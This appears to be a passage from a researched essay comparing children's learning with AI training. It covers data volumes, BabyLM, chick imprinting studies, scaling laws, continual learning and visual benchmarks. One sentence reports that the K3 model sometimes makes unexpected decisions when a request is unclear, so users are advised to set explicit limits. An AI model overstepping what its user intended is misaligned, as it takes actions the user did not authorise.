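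The close match in timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because Raviv and colleagues adjusted three settings for each child to fit that child's progress. One setting controlled when the second part of the model started learning quickly. They based it on the age at which the child knew half the words on the list, so the model was almost certain to be close at that point. "Knowing" a word like "cup" also meant different things, since the child understood it and the model could only predict how the word would continue.

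The experiments with recordings of one child, given the pseudonym Coral, are more revealing. With all the speech recorded for Coral, about ten million words a year, the model learned nearly the whole list by 24 months. With 70% of each day's speech it learned about nine-tenths as many words, but with 30% it learned only 80 words, and with 10% it learned none. If other models need as much speech as this one, head-camera recordings that cover 1% of a child's waking hours may be too short.

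A model that heard each day's speech only once learned very little. Getting most of the benefit of replay took 25 to 30 rounds a day. A child's brain may also replay the day's speech during sleep, but nobody knows whether it does so anything like 25 times.

The models were also trained on much cleaner speech than the children heard. Raviv and colleagues transcribed the original recordings and had a computer read the transcripts aloud in a few women's voices, which removed the sound of the television, the echoes and people talking over each other. Training a model on 30 months of this speech took 42 hours on a single chip, about 1/500 of the time a child would take to hear it.

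### A child's ration of text

Babies learn language much faster and more efficiently than large language models, as Wilkins (2026) notes in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*. BabyLM, the annual competition that has repeatedly tested curricula, was set up to narrow that gap. Teams train a language model on no more than 100 million words or, in a smaller category, 10 million. Coral would hear 100 million words in about ten years and 10 million in one year.

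Many of the test questions use pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Other tests check whether the model can tell if one statement follows from another, or whether it has learned a rule of grammar instead of a superficial pattern.

In the first round, in 2023, the winning model got about 85% of the grammar pairs right. Its overall score was higher than that of Llama 2, a Meta model trained on about two trillion word fragments. But Llama 2 did better on tests of understanding, and it could write an essay or a computer program, which the BabyLM winner probably could not.

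The winner built on the LTG-BERT design, which Wilcox (2025) recommends as a starting point for small language models. LTG-BERT hides words throughout a passage and predicts them from the text on both sides, rather than predicting only the next word. This gives it more clues about each missing word, but people don't listen to speech this way. The 2024 winner combined both kinds of prediction. By then, curricula had mostly produced disappointing results, although The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* describes one exception from that year.

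The early winners needed less data partly because they used more computation. A model can go through the same 100 million words hundreds of times, and in 2024 the organisers found that teams that used more computation tended to get better results. In 2025, they limited training to ten passes through the text. The winners of that round included a diffusion model, which fills in a passage's missing words over several steps, and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each word.

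Another 2025 winner learned partly by interacting with a teacher, in a category that allowed a second model to respond to what the learner wrote. This is a small step towards nurture, but the teacher may have trained on far more language than any child hears. Results in this category can therefore show whether feedback helps, but not whether the amount of language a child hears is enough.

The BabyLM competition has shown that a machine can learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears. This matters because some linguists had argued that children must be born with much of this knowledge. But the models learn from text, in which the words are already spelled out and separated by spaces, and some of that text comes from books and encyclopedia articles. Adding pictures has not helped much. In 2024, no team in the category for pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline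 models.

### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Head cameras record only part of what a child has seen, so a model and a child never learn from exactly the same experience. Researchers can match a model's experience more closely to that of a newly hatched chick, because they can control the chick's surroundings completely.

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches chicks in the dark and raises each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the chick sees only one object, turning back and forth on a screen. Chicks imprint, meaning they become attached to something they see early in life, normally their mother, and try to stay near it. In the second week, one screen shows the familiar object from a new angle and the other shows a different object. Most chicks spend more time near the familiar one, so they can recognize it from angles they have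 never seen.

In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained artificial neural networks on what a chick would see in the same chamber. They built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it and recorded its view. The networks learned by treating images taken close together in time as views of the same thing. Like the chicks, they learned to recognize the object from new angles, so they didn't need more visual experience than a chick for this task.

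The same year, the group tried a harder version in which the artificial chick controlled its own movements and received a curiosity-based reward. It developed a preference, much like imprinting, for the object it grew up with. But it tended to recognize the object only from familiar angles, while almost all the real chicks also recognized it from new ones.

In the easier experiment, the researchers tested what the networks had learned by training a simple classifier on top of them with labelled pictures, which is help that a chick doesn't get. A network can therefore contain the information needed to recognize an object without being able to use it to decide where to walk. The questions that Aw and colleagues designed for their model provided similar help.

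Evolution has also prepared a chick's brain for following its mother, so the chick starts with more than a general ability to learn. The comparison shows that an ordinary network can learn one visual skill from a chick's experience, but not that the chick learned it the same way.

### What the cameras missed

The single child in BabyView was awake for about 6,400 hours between 9 and 30 months, at ten hours a day, so the 132 hours of video cover about 2% of that time. A head camera shows where the head is pointing, which isn't always where the eyes are looking. Video also leaves out touch and the commands that moved the child's muscles. The Princeton recordings cover far more of each day, but the models trained on them used only the words.

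Recordings also can't respond to the model that learns from them. A girl who says "ball" and gets the ball has learned that the word works, and if she gets a bottle instead, she can try again. The model has only the recording of what happened when she tried. It can't drop the cup again to see if it still falls, as a toddler would.

The models benefit more from the child than the hours of video suggest, because his curiosity and his parents shaped the data. The camera points at the ball because the boy turned to look at it, and his parents say "ball" because they can see that he is interested. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that his actions, attention and social life helped their model, which had no curiosity or parents of its own, to succeed.

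A model that learns from recordings of what a child saw and heard reuses the results of that child's nurture, and can do so in hours. Its success therefore doesn't show that learning is possible without nurture. A developer could train a machine this way without raising it, but would still need recordings from children whom somebody had raised.

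## Why do children need so much less data than AI systems?

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that a child has heard between 24 and 84 million words by the age of 12. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion word fragments, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Four fragments make about three English words, so this is about 25 trillion words, between 300,000 and a million times as many as the child heard.

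These totals exaggerate the gap, because the model also learned far more than the child. Few 12-year-olds can write computer programs, draft contracts and translate between dozens of languages. A fairer question is how much data a machine needs to match a child at one ability. For grammar, the gap nearly disappears, since the BabyLM models learned most of English grammar from 100 million words. Understanding seems harder. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that models trained on transcripts of the speech around individual children scaled acceptably on grammar, but on meaning and knowledge of the world they lagged behind models trained on synthetic text. Nobody knows how many words a machine would need to follow a story as well as a 12-year-old does.

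### Adults bring a childhood with them

Driving seems to show an even larger gap. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Tesla's customers have driven about ten billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is more than 300 million hours, or about 17 million times the teenager's practice.

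But the teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to steer a bicycle. Counting those years, which contain about 80,000 waking hours, reduces the ratio to about 4,000. Both ratios are rough because Tesla doesn't necessarily train on every mile, but including the teenager's childhood removes a large part of the gap.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much adults rely on what they already know. Forty people played a small game, without instructions, in which a robot has to reach a princess. They finished it with about 3,000 key presses on average. When the researchers redrew the game with meaningless textures, another 40 people needed about 6,500. A reinforcement learning program with a curiosity reward needed about four million actions for either version.

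The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. Dubey and colleagues made several versions with the same layout and the same shortest route, and 120 people played each one:

| What the researchers changed | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 minutes |
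| Misleading pictures replaced them, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 minutes |
| Plain blocks replaced them, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| The background looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| The background did too, and no two platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 minutes |
| All these visual cues were missing at once | 20 minutes |

In the hardest version, players died about 40 times on average, up from about three, and moved almost at random. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. The average of 20 minutes therefore probably understates the difficulty.

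Dubey and colleagues also checked whether their changes had just made the game harder for any learner to see. They repeated the main changes in the small game and gave it to the reinforcement learning program. Most of the changes made no significant difference to the program, so the human players had slowed down mainly because they could no longer use what they knew.

Hiding the cues made people about 11 times slower, while in the small game the program had needed more than 1,000 times as many actions as people. Prior knowledge could still explain more than the factor of 11, because players kept much of it when the cues were hidden. They knew that games have goals, that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and shuffled the keys, even they struggled to finish the game, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of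 times.

The experiment explains why adults learn a new task quickly, but not how they first learned about keys, ladders and falling from a childhood's worth of experience. It also doesn't explain why pretrained AI systems, which bring knowledge to a new task too, need so many more examples than people do. Patel points out that AI companies still pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, while an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

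In a 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, Samuel Knoche points out that a pretrained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its instructions. A model can adapt quickly within one conversation, but making the new skill reliable and permanent usually takes much more training.

### What the other senses add

A child also sees, hears, touches and moves. In 2024, the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. Knoche recalculated this for a 12-year-old, using a lower estimate of how much information each fibre of the optic nerve carries and allowing for the overlap between the two eyes:

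12 million bits per second × 200 million waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A collection of 40 trillion word fragments, at about four bits of real information each, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, the child receives 15 times as much data as the model, so there is no shortfall to explain.

Patel's count is far lower, at tens or hundreds of billions of fragments for all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood. That is roughly a hundred to a few thousand times less than V4-Pro's training data. The estimates differ so much because most of what the eyes send to the brain is repetitive. A child who spends an hour in a familiar room receives about 43 billion bits by Knoche's method, but may see almost nothing new. Many current models also train on pictures and video, so a comparison that includes what the child sees should include that data too.

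People born blind provide a better test than either calculation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, estimates that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, except at tasks that directly involve sight. If children can miss nearly all of this data without becoming less intelligent in general, the quantity of data can't explain why children learn so well from few words.

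Blind children still touch things, move about and hear people talk, so some experience of the physical world may be essential even if sight isn't. Many people born deafblind also develop normal intelligence, with even less sensory data. They generally depend on skilled teaching through touch, which suggests that a little well-chosen experience can replace a lot of ordinary experience.

Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer words than hearing people. This argument is less convincing, because a deaf child with fluent signing parents may see plenty of language. Adults who first encountered a sign language late in childhood also have lasting difficulties, which suggests that people can get too little language, or get it too late.

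### What evolution could pass on

Perhaps children need less data because evolution has already done most of the training. For hundreds of millions of years, selection favored human ancestors whose brains worked well. On this view, a baby is like a pretrained model, and childhood only adapts it to a particular time and place.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador showed in 2019 why this can't be literally true. A human brain has about 100 billion nerve cells, each with at least 1,000 connections. Picking out one cell from 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a complete list of the connections would need:

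10¹¹ cells × 10³ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The human genome has about three billion letters. Each letter is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about six billion bits. A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too long to fit. Zador concluded that the genome must instead contain compressed rules for wiring a brain, such as which types of cell should connect with which. He also argued that these rules give animals many of their abilities before they have learned anything.

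Patel similarly compares the genome with AI models. Even at half a byte each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes, about 1,000 times the size of the genome. He suggests that evolution set the brain's learning goals and general design, and that the equivalent of training the parameters still happens during each person's life.

The argument rules out inheriting a large store of facts, but even a short inherited rule can save a lot of learning. The program in the video-game experiment used a type of network that applies the same detectors to every part of the picture. A programmer can specify this in a few lines of code, which in effect build in the assumption that things that look alike are alike. When Dubey and colleagues made similar things look different, the program needed nearly twice as many actions. None of their other visual changes slowed it down.

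Babies seem to start with some useful rules too. In a 1991 study, newborns less than an hour old turned their eyes and heads further to follow a moving pattern that looked like a face than one with scrambled features. According to a summary of later development by Dubey and colleagues, infants expect an object to move as a connected whole by two months and start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but can't recognize individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. The abilities that appear earliest correspond to the cues that mattered most in the game. This doesn't prove that those abilities are inborn, since a two-month-old has already been awake for several hundred hours.

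Engineers can build in some of this knowledge. In a DARPA competition on infant common sense, a group at MIT combined a neural network with a program that inferred an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions. The system succeeded on 98% of tasks based on infant development, according to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences' *What Children Can Teach Us About Building Better AI* (2025). Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says that people "start out intelligent at simple things" and build on that. The result supports the idea that a system can start with such abilities, but not that it will then develop an adult mind.

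Pretraining has no exact human equivalent. The capital of Peru can't be in anyone's genome, so a model that learns it during pretraining is doing what people do in childhood or at school. But the model also learns very general skills, such as noticing that one part of a pattern depends on another part far away, and evolution could have prepared the brain for those. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, says that whatever evolution did to prepare infants for learning has very little to do with language.

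Knoche describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2026) that separates general preparation from knowledge. They trained a network on changing grid patterns, each produced by a different hidden rule, and then on ordinary text. The patterns contained no words or facts, yet the network learned from text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. This preparation also worked better than preliminary training on ten times as much web text. An evolved head start could therefore help a child learn language without containing any language, though an effect of this size would explain very little of a 300,000-fold gap.

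Nobody has a good way to calculate how much data evolution saves children. It probably saves the most on ancient skills, such as seeing objects, moving and reading other people's intentions. It could have done much less to prepare people specifically for driving or programming, because both are so recent.

### Practising in imagination

A learner can also get more from each experience by thinking about it. A driver who skids once can imagine braking earlier or steering the other way. A machine needs a world model to do this, and most reinforcement learning for language models doesn't use a separate one.

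Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented in 2025, learned to play Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing:

1. The system learned from the recordings to predict what would appear on the screen after each movement of the mouse or press of a key.
2. It learned to imitate the players and to predict when they would earn a reward, such as for finding iron.
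3. It practised inside its own predictions and became more likely to repeat whatever led to imagined rewards.

Dreamer 4 never played the real game during training. When the researchers tested it there, it became the first program to find diamonds after learning only from recordings. Finding diamonds takes thousands of actions in the right order, and Dreamer 4 succeeded in fewer than one attempt in a hundred, but it outperformed an earlier system that had used 100 times as much data. Its world model could also learn most of what it needed about the effects of actions when only 100 hours of the recordings included the players' mouse and keyboard commands. The rest could be plain video, which is far more plentiful.

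EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, learned old Atari games by playing them. It used its world model to compare possible moves before acting, and returned to its earlier games to learn more from them as it improved. After about two hours of play on each of 26 games, the researchers compared its scores with those of human testers:

normalised score = (program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

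On a scale where 1 matches the human, EfficientZero V2's median score was 1.29, and it beat the human on 15 of the 26 games. A 2015 Atari program from Google DeepMind needed about 38 days of play per game, roughly 450 times as long as EfficientZero V2. Better methods can therefore close a very large gap, at least in a small world with frequent rewards. In the detective game *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare, EfficientZero V2 scored about 100 and the human about 70,000.

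Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of the comparison with people. AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games, played about 40 million games against itself in one of its training runs. Even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had simulated the rest, Byrnes would still count all 40 million, because no person could imagine that many. People also mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings while they imagine things, so imagined practice takes up some of the waking hours they could spend on real experience.

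His objection is right about the brain but matters less to an engineer. Real practice is slow and may damage a robot, while imagined practice needs only computation, so imagining a million spills is worthwhile if it prevents a hundred real ones.

Children also choose much of their own data, unlike a model that learns from a fixed collection of text. MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences describes a study in which 144 babies looked longer at new animals than at familiar ones, much as a mathematical model of efficient exploration predicted. In the robot experiments, however, curiosity typically reduced the practice needed by a factor of two or three, so its measured benefit is small compared with the gap between the number of words children hear and the number AI models train on.

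### What a bigger network can save

Large networks generally need less data than small ones to reach the same result. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a formula for this, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word fragment. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because people's writing isn't completely predictable. N is the number of parameters, and A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from the network's limited size. D is the number of fragments in the training data, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate the other numbers by training many models and fitting the formula to the results.

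Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original estimates and calculated new ones:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments of training data has a predicted loss of about 1.97. Its limited size accounts for 0.08 of this and its limited data for another 0.08. A larger network reduces the loss from size, so it can afford more loss from a shortage of data and still end up with the same total:

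| Parameters | Data needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion fragments |
| 1 trillion | 350 billion |
| 100 trillion | 210 billion |
| Unlimited | 190 billion |

The human brain has 100 trillion or more synapses. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, the brain belongs in the third row, where a network needs about a seventh as much data as the one in the first row. An even larger network would need only slightly less. Patel similarly estimates that a network of unlimited size would need about a tenth as much data, and concludes that size can't explain the gap.

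Patel's figure assumes that the developers started with the best balance of model size and data for their computing budget. Companies often train a smaller model on more data because it is cheaper to run, and making such a model larger would save more data. For V4-Pro's 33 trillion fragments, the formula gives a saving of about 8 times if all 1.6 trillion parameters count, or about 77 times if only the 49 billion used for each fragment count. Both figures are rough, because Hoffmann and colleagues did not design the formula for models that use only some of their parameters at a time.

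Network size may matter most in driving. Knoche notes that one of Tesla's car computers has 16 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most about 32 billion small parameters, thousands of times fewer than a human driver's synapses. According to the formula, more miles of driving data cannot remove the loss caused by too small a network.

The formula is least reliable for anything like a child. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that has heard 84 million words has about one word fragment per million parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude five models from their main estimate because the formula fitted them badly, and these were the ones with the least data for their size. Even they had about one fragment for every few parameters. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, confirmed that the errors are largest when size and data are most out of balance. They proposed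 a different formula:

L = (A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ)ᵏ + E

The extra exponent k lets the effects of size and data on loss depend on each other. In one test, the new formula reduced the average error in predicting much larger training runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. But size still doesn't explain why children need so much less data. Whatever k is, two networks have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal, so even unlimited size can reduce the data needed by only a limited amount.

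Both formulas also assume a standard way of training. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) looked for the best result from 200 million fragments, about as much language as Patel thinks a person encounters by adulthood. The researchers repeated the data, used larger models with stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. Together, these changes matched the standard method with about a fifth of the data. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains are extremely large networks that make very big adjustments while learning from small, varied and carefully filtered sets of data. This is a hypothesis, but if it is right, an artificial network trained the same way might need much less data than the formulas predict.

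Loss is also an imperfect measure of what children achieve. Language models already predict the next word better than people do, yet people learn many things from fewer examples. A small improvement in prediction might bring a large improvement in learning new skills, or none at all, and the formula doesn't show which.

### Is a learning method missing?

Knoche believes that these explanations together are enough. He thinks the rest of the gap consists of a few missing pieces that researchers already roughly understand, such as world models, replaying past experience, artificial training data and learning that continues during use. Most of them save data by using more computation.

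On the figures already given, a bigger network might cut the data needed by a factor of 77 at the most favourable estimate, and better use of the same text might cut it by another factor of five. These savings overlap, but even if they multiplied in full, they would account for a factor of about 400 in a gap of at least 300,000. That would leave a factor of nearly 800 to be explained by the senses, evolution, better learning methods and everything V4-Pro knows that a child doesn't. These could well cover the rest, but nobody has shown that they do.

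Byrnes thinks that researchers have not yet discovered how the brain learns. He accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with all of a self-driving company's data. In the fairer test he proposes, any general learning program that exists today would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and would then get 30 hours of practice in a real car. He says that no known program would then drive as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it, because training it this way would be far easier than what the self-driving companies have done.

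Knoche replies that the resulting network might be too big for a car's computer. He gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and some ordinary improvements, could drive as well as a person. He also concedes that researchers still lack some ideas about how to train a world model that transfers what it learns to new situations.

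They therefore disagree more about how new the missing piece will be than about whether one is missing. Knoche expects it to resemble current methods and to need a lot of computation, while Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm that needs far less computation. Byrnes relies less on data efficiency than on other differences between brains and language models, including that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a language model. He also argues that a learning method small enough to fit in the genome can't be very complicated.

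The last argument gives some hope that people could find the method, but it doesn't show that the method would run quickly, since even a short program can take a long time. The driving test would be better evidence, because it gives the machine a comparable amount of experience before the lessons begin. If a machine passed it with a fixed body and no caregivers, developers could match a teenager's quick learning without maturation or nurture. If every known method failed, they still wouldn't know whether the machine had lacked a better algorithm, a larger network or something in a human upbringing that the virtual worlds left out.

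## Do today's AI systems show that no childhood is needed?

Nobody has run Byrnes's driving test, but AI companies have trained systems that had no body or caregiver and that do some adult work faster than skilled people. One clear exception would refute the claim that a machine needs a childhood, so these systems are direct evidence on that question, at least for the kinds of work they can do.

### Adult work without an upbringing

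In July 2026, Kimi (2026), the AI brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, introduced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that works with text, pictures and video. In one test, K3 had to reproduce known relations between three properties of neutron stars. It compared more than 20 papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code, tried more than 300 descriptions of how matter behaves inside such a star, and found inconsistencies in the published formulas. This took about two hours, while an experienced researcher would take one to two weeks. In another test, K3 worked alone for 48 hours to design a chip that could run a tiny language model, and checked the design in simulation. During 2026, AI systems also proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

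Pretraining alone doesn't produce such abilities. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, for example by testing code or verifying a proof. Kimi made its October 2026 model, K3.1 Pro, by giving K3 much more of this practice in hundreds of fields.

The argument that no childhood is needed is that today's AI systems do some intellectual work as well as trained adults, even though their developers did not raise them and their networks did not grow. A machine can therefore learn to do that work without being raised or growing. The reasoning is sound, and there is no longer much doubt that these systems match trained adults at some work in mathematics and programming. People who still think a machine needs a childhood have to argue that the systems lack something else that matters.

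### Gopnik's stone soup

Alison Gopnik, who sees childhood as a period of protected exploration, thinks people misunderstand what today's AI systems are. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) tells three stories about intelligence, featuring a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. The golem of legend is a clay figure that comes to life and escapes its maker's control. Gopnik told the Templeton Foundation that this story doesn't describe what current systems do, although many people expect AI to turn out this way.

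Gopnik had already offered stone soup as the better comparison in a talk, *The Golem vs. Stone Soup* (2024). In the folk tale, travellers promise a village soup made only from stones, then say that a carrot, an onion and some meat would improve it. The villagers supply the food, and the soup is good. In Gopnik's version, technology companies promise intelligence from a few algorithms, then ask for everything people have written and for more people to rate the answers.

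The story reflects an argument that passing on knowledge and discovering something new are different abilities. A language model learns to predict what people have written, so it can pass on what they know. In a 2025 article in *Science*, Gopnik and three colleagues therefore grouped such models with writing, print and markets as "cultural and social technologies" that let people use what others have learned. Discovering something new requires acting on the world, seeing what happens and changing one's mind. Gopnik is known for the hypothesis that children learn much as scientists do (Conversations with Tyler, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, 2025). On this view, training a language model on more text will never enable it to make discoveries, because that training doesn't teach it how.

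In an experiment described by Gopnik (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023), four-year-olds saw machines on a screen that lit up for some combinations of virtual blocks but not others. The children tried things out and soon understood how each machine worked. Language models of the time, including GPT-3, did badly when given the same problem in words. That result is now old, and the comparison was unequal because the children could experiment while the models could only read a description.

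The new theorems are a more serious problem for Gopnik's argument. Nobody had written those proofs down, so the systems can't have been passing them on. A system that only repeated the literature also couldn't have noticed that K3's astrophysics papers contradicted one another.

Gopnik could reply that practising on checkable problems is a form of exploration, and that it supplied what pretraining lacked. That is reasonable, but it implies that developers can use a proof checker and enough chips to add exploration to a finished language model. The argument then applies only to subjects a computer can't check by itself. A program can check a proof in seconds, but someone has to try a glue in a damp bathroom to find out whether it will hold.

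### Sutton's case for experience

Richard Sutton, whose team helped to open the robot kindergarten in Beijing, makes a broader objection. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models are the wrong starting point for intelligence. His reasoning has roughly four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.
2. A learner can only get better at achieving a goal if something in the world shows whether its actions worked.
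3. A language model learns what a person would say next. It doesn't learn what would happen next, and nothing that happens afterwards corrects it.
4. Real intelligence therefore has to come from an agent that acts, observes the results and keeps learning from them throughout its life.

Patel objected that children learn a great deal by imitating adults. Sutton thinks imitation plays a small part, and pointed out that squirrels learn about the world without school. When Patel cited the models' success at mathematics, Sutton replied that mathematics means working out what follows from assumptions, whereas a learner has to discover how the physical world behaves.

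The best evidence for Sutton comes from the board game Go. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had first learned from human games, beat one of the world's best players. The next year, a new version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it beat the 2016 program in all 100 games they played. It did not need human games to reach this level, and learning from them may have held the earlier program back.

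Nobody has repeated this for work as varied as research or programming. The leading systems there all start with human writing and add practice later. Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, gave an example themselves in an April 2025 essay. AlphaProof, which earned medal-level scores on Olympiad problems, began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. Those proofs made it possible for the program to generate about 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

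This kind of practice also weakens the third step of Sutton's argument. A model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the error message is learning from what happened. But it does so only during training, so the fourth step is unaffected.

Even if Sutton is right, a machine might not need a childhood. He wants an agent that never stops learning, but it doesn't follow that its body or senses should mature. His example of squirrels also suggests that teachers matter less than most developmental roboticists think.

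### Learning that stops

Developers normally fix a model's parameters before they release it. If a user corrects the model, the correction stays in the text of that conversation and does not carry over to the next. K3 can take in a million word fragments at once, or about 750,000 words. That is roughly the number of words that Coral, the child in the Princeton recordings, heard in four weeks.

Kimi advises users to write explicit limits into an instruction file for its K3 model, which sometimes makes unexpected decisions when a request is unclear. A new employee would also overstep at first, but after a few corrections would know what the boss wanted, including things the boss had never said.

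Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have debated Steven Byrnes's argument that imitation can't produce a system that keeps learning. Studying a new subject for a year changes a person's brain. A model with fixed parameters can imitate what that person would write at the start or end of the year, but it can rely only on its notes to get from one to the other. One reader estimated that if machines learned on the job 100 times more slowly than people, a task that a person picks up after five or ten demonstrations would take a machine 500 to 1,000, which few employers would provide.

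Others in the discussion thought the obstacle was mainly economic. A company that replaces its model every few months has little reason to let the old one keep learning. Each customer would also need a separate copy and would have to start again after an upgrade. Additional practice raised K3.1 Pro's score on Kimi's own test of long programming tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%, which shows that a finished model can learn more. But that took a large training run at the company, and nobody has shown that a model can learn as reliably from one customer's corrections.

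A human-equivalent AI has to be able to learn a new job, and current systems fall short of this. That shortfall is only weak evidence that AI needs a childhood. Adults keep learning for decades, so whatever lets them do so isn't confined to childhood. The machine may need a better way to learn, but it isn't obvious that raising it like a child would provide one.

### Testing the models on children's puzzles

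In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match one-year-olds at seeing and moving. If that is still true, AI's successes in mathematics may be misleading, because a machine could have learned the adult part of human intelligence without the abilities that underlie it.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) tested AI models' vision with 388 picture puzzles that need little language or knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle, counting the blocks in a stack or finding the piece that fits a gap. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7%, the highest of the 11 leading models compared, while 16 adults averaged 94.1%. On the block-counting puzzles, where some blocks were hidden behind others, no model got more than 20.5% right, while the adults made no mistakes.

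In one puzzle, tangled lines join a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to the bins they go into. A person simply follows each line. Gemini instead described each line's route in words, lost track where the lines crossed, and swapped two of the bins. Chen and colleagues think this is typical, because the models turn a picture into something like a description, which loses the exact course of a curve.

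Three-year-olds did not find the tasks easy, despite headlines such as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. By The Decoder's reading of the chart, they got about 40% right on a short version of the test, compared with about 45% for Gemini, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Most of the other models did score below the three-year-olds. The short version had only 20 questions, and the 20 children in each age group all came from one school, so small differences mean little.

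Six months later the scores looked completely different. Kimi published these in July 2026, when it introduced K3:

| Developer | January 2026 | July 2026, with Python |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 14.2% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 90.5% (Claude Fable 5) |
| OpenAI | 34.4% (GPT-5.2) | 88.9% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Moonshot | not tested at this size | 85.7% (Kimi K3) |
| Adults | 94.1% | |

The best model was now 3.6 points behind the adults, or about 14 of the 388 questions. The January result is out of date as proof that AI can't see as well as a small child.

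The two columns don't measure quite the same thing, however. In July, the models could write and run Python programs, which let them enlarge part of a picture or compare two shapes pixel by pixel. Kimi reported no BabyVision scores without Python, but it did report them for ZeroBench, another set of hard picture questions, where Claude Fable 5 got 23% without Python and 46% with it. Some of the improvement on BabyVision therefore probably came from using Python. Developers can also train models for this kind of puzzle, and Chen and colleagues had collected 1,400 extra examples to see how much training would help.

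Whether the system uses a tool doesn't matter to someone who just wants the puzzle solved, since people trace mazes with a pencil. It matters more for a robot that has to catch a cup sliding off a tray, because the robot can't stop to write a program to find the cup's edge.

Other tests still show weaknesses. On PerceptionBench, Kimi's own test of basic visual perception, the best score in July was 59.7%. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests quick visual judgements, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and reports that giving models more time to reason doesn't solve the problem. Scale Labs lists a best score of 55.4% on this test, by a version of Gemini 4, and 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both tests are newer than BabyVision and may not stay difficult for any longer than it did. They also include problems that no toddler could do, so they are poor evidence about what a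 childhood provides.

The models acquired these abilities in a different order from children, and that order is more revealing than any single score. The *Technical Performance* chapter of Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but a best score of 50.6% for reading clocks with hands, which people read correctly about 90% of the time. A child learns to follow a line with a finger, then to tell the time, and only much later, if ever, to write a proof, whereas the models got good at proofs first. Weng and colleagues argued that complex skills have to wait for simple ones. Some surely do, but models can evidently learn advanced mathematics before they have the visual skills of a six-year-old.

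### Moving like a one-year-old

The other half of Moravec's observation, that physical skills are hard for machines, has held up better. Even robots that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen have a far narrower range of manual skills than an adult.

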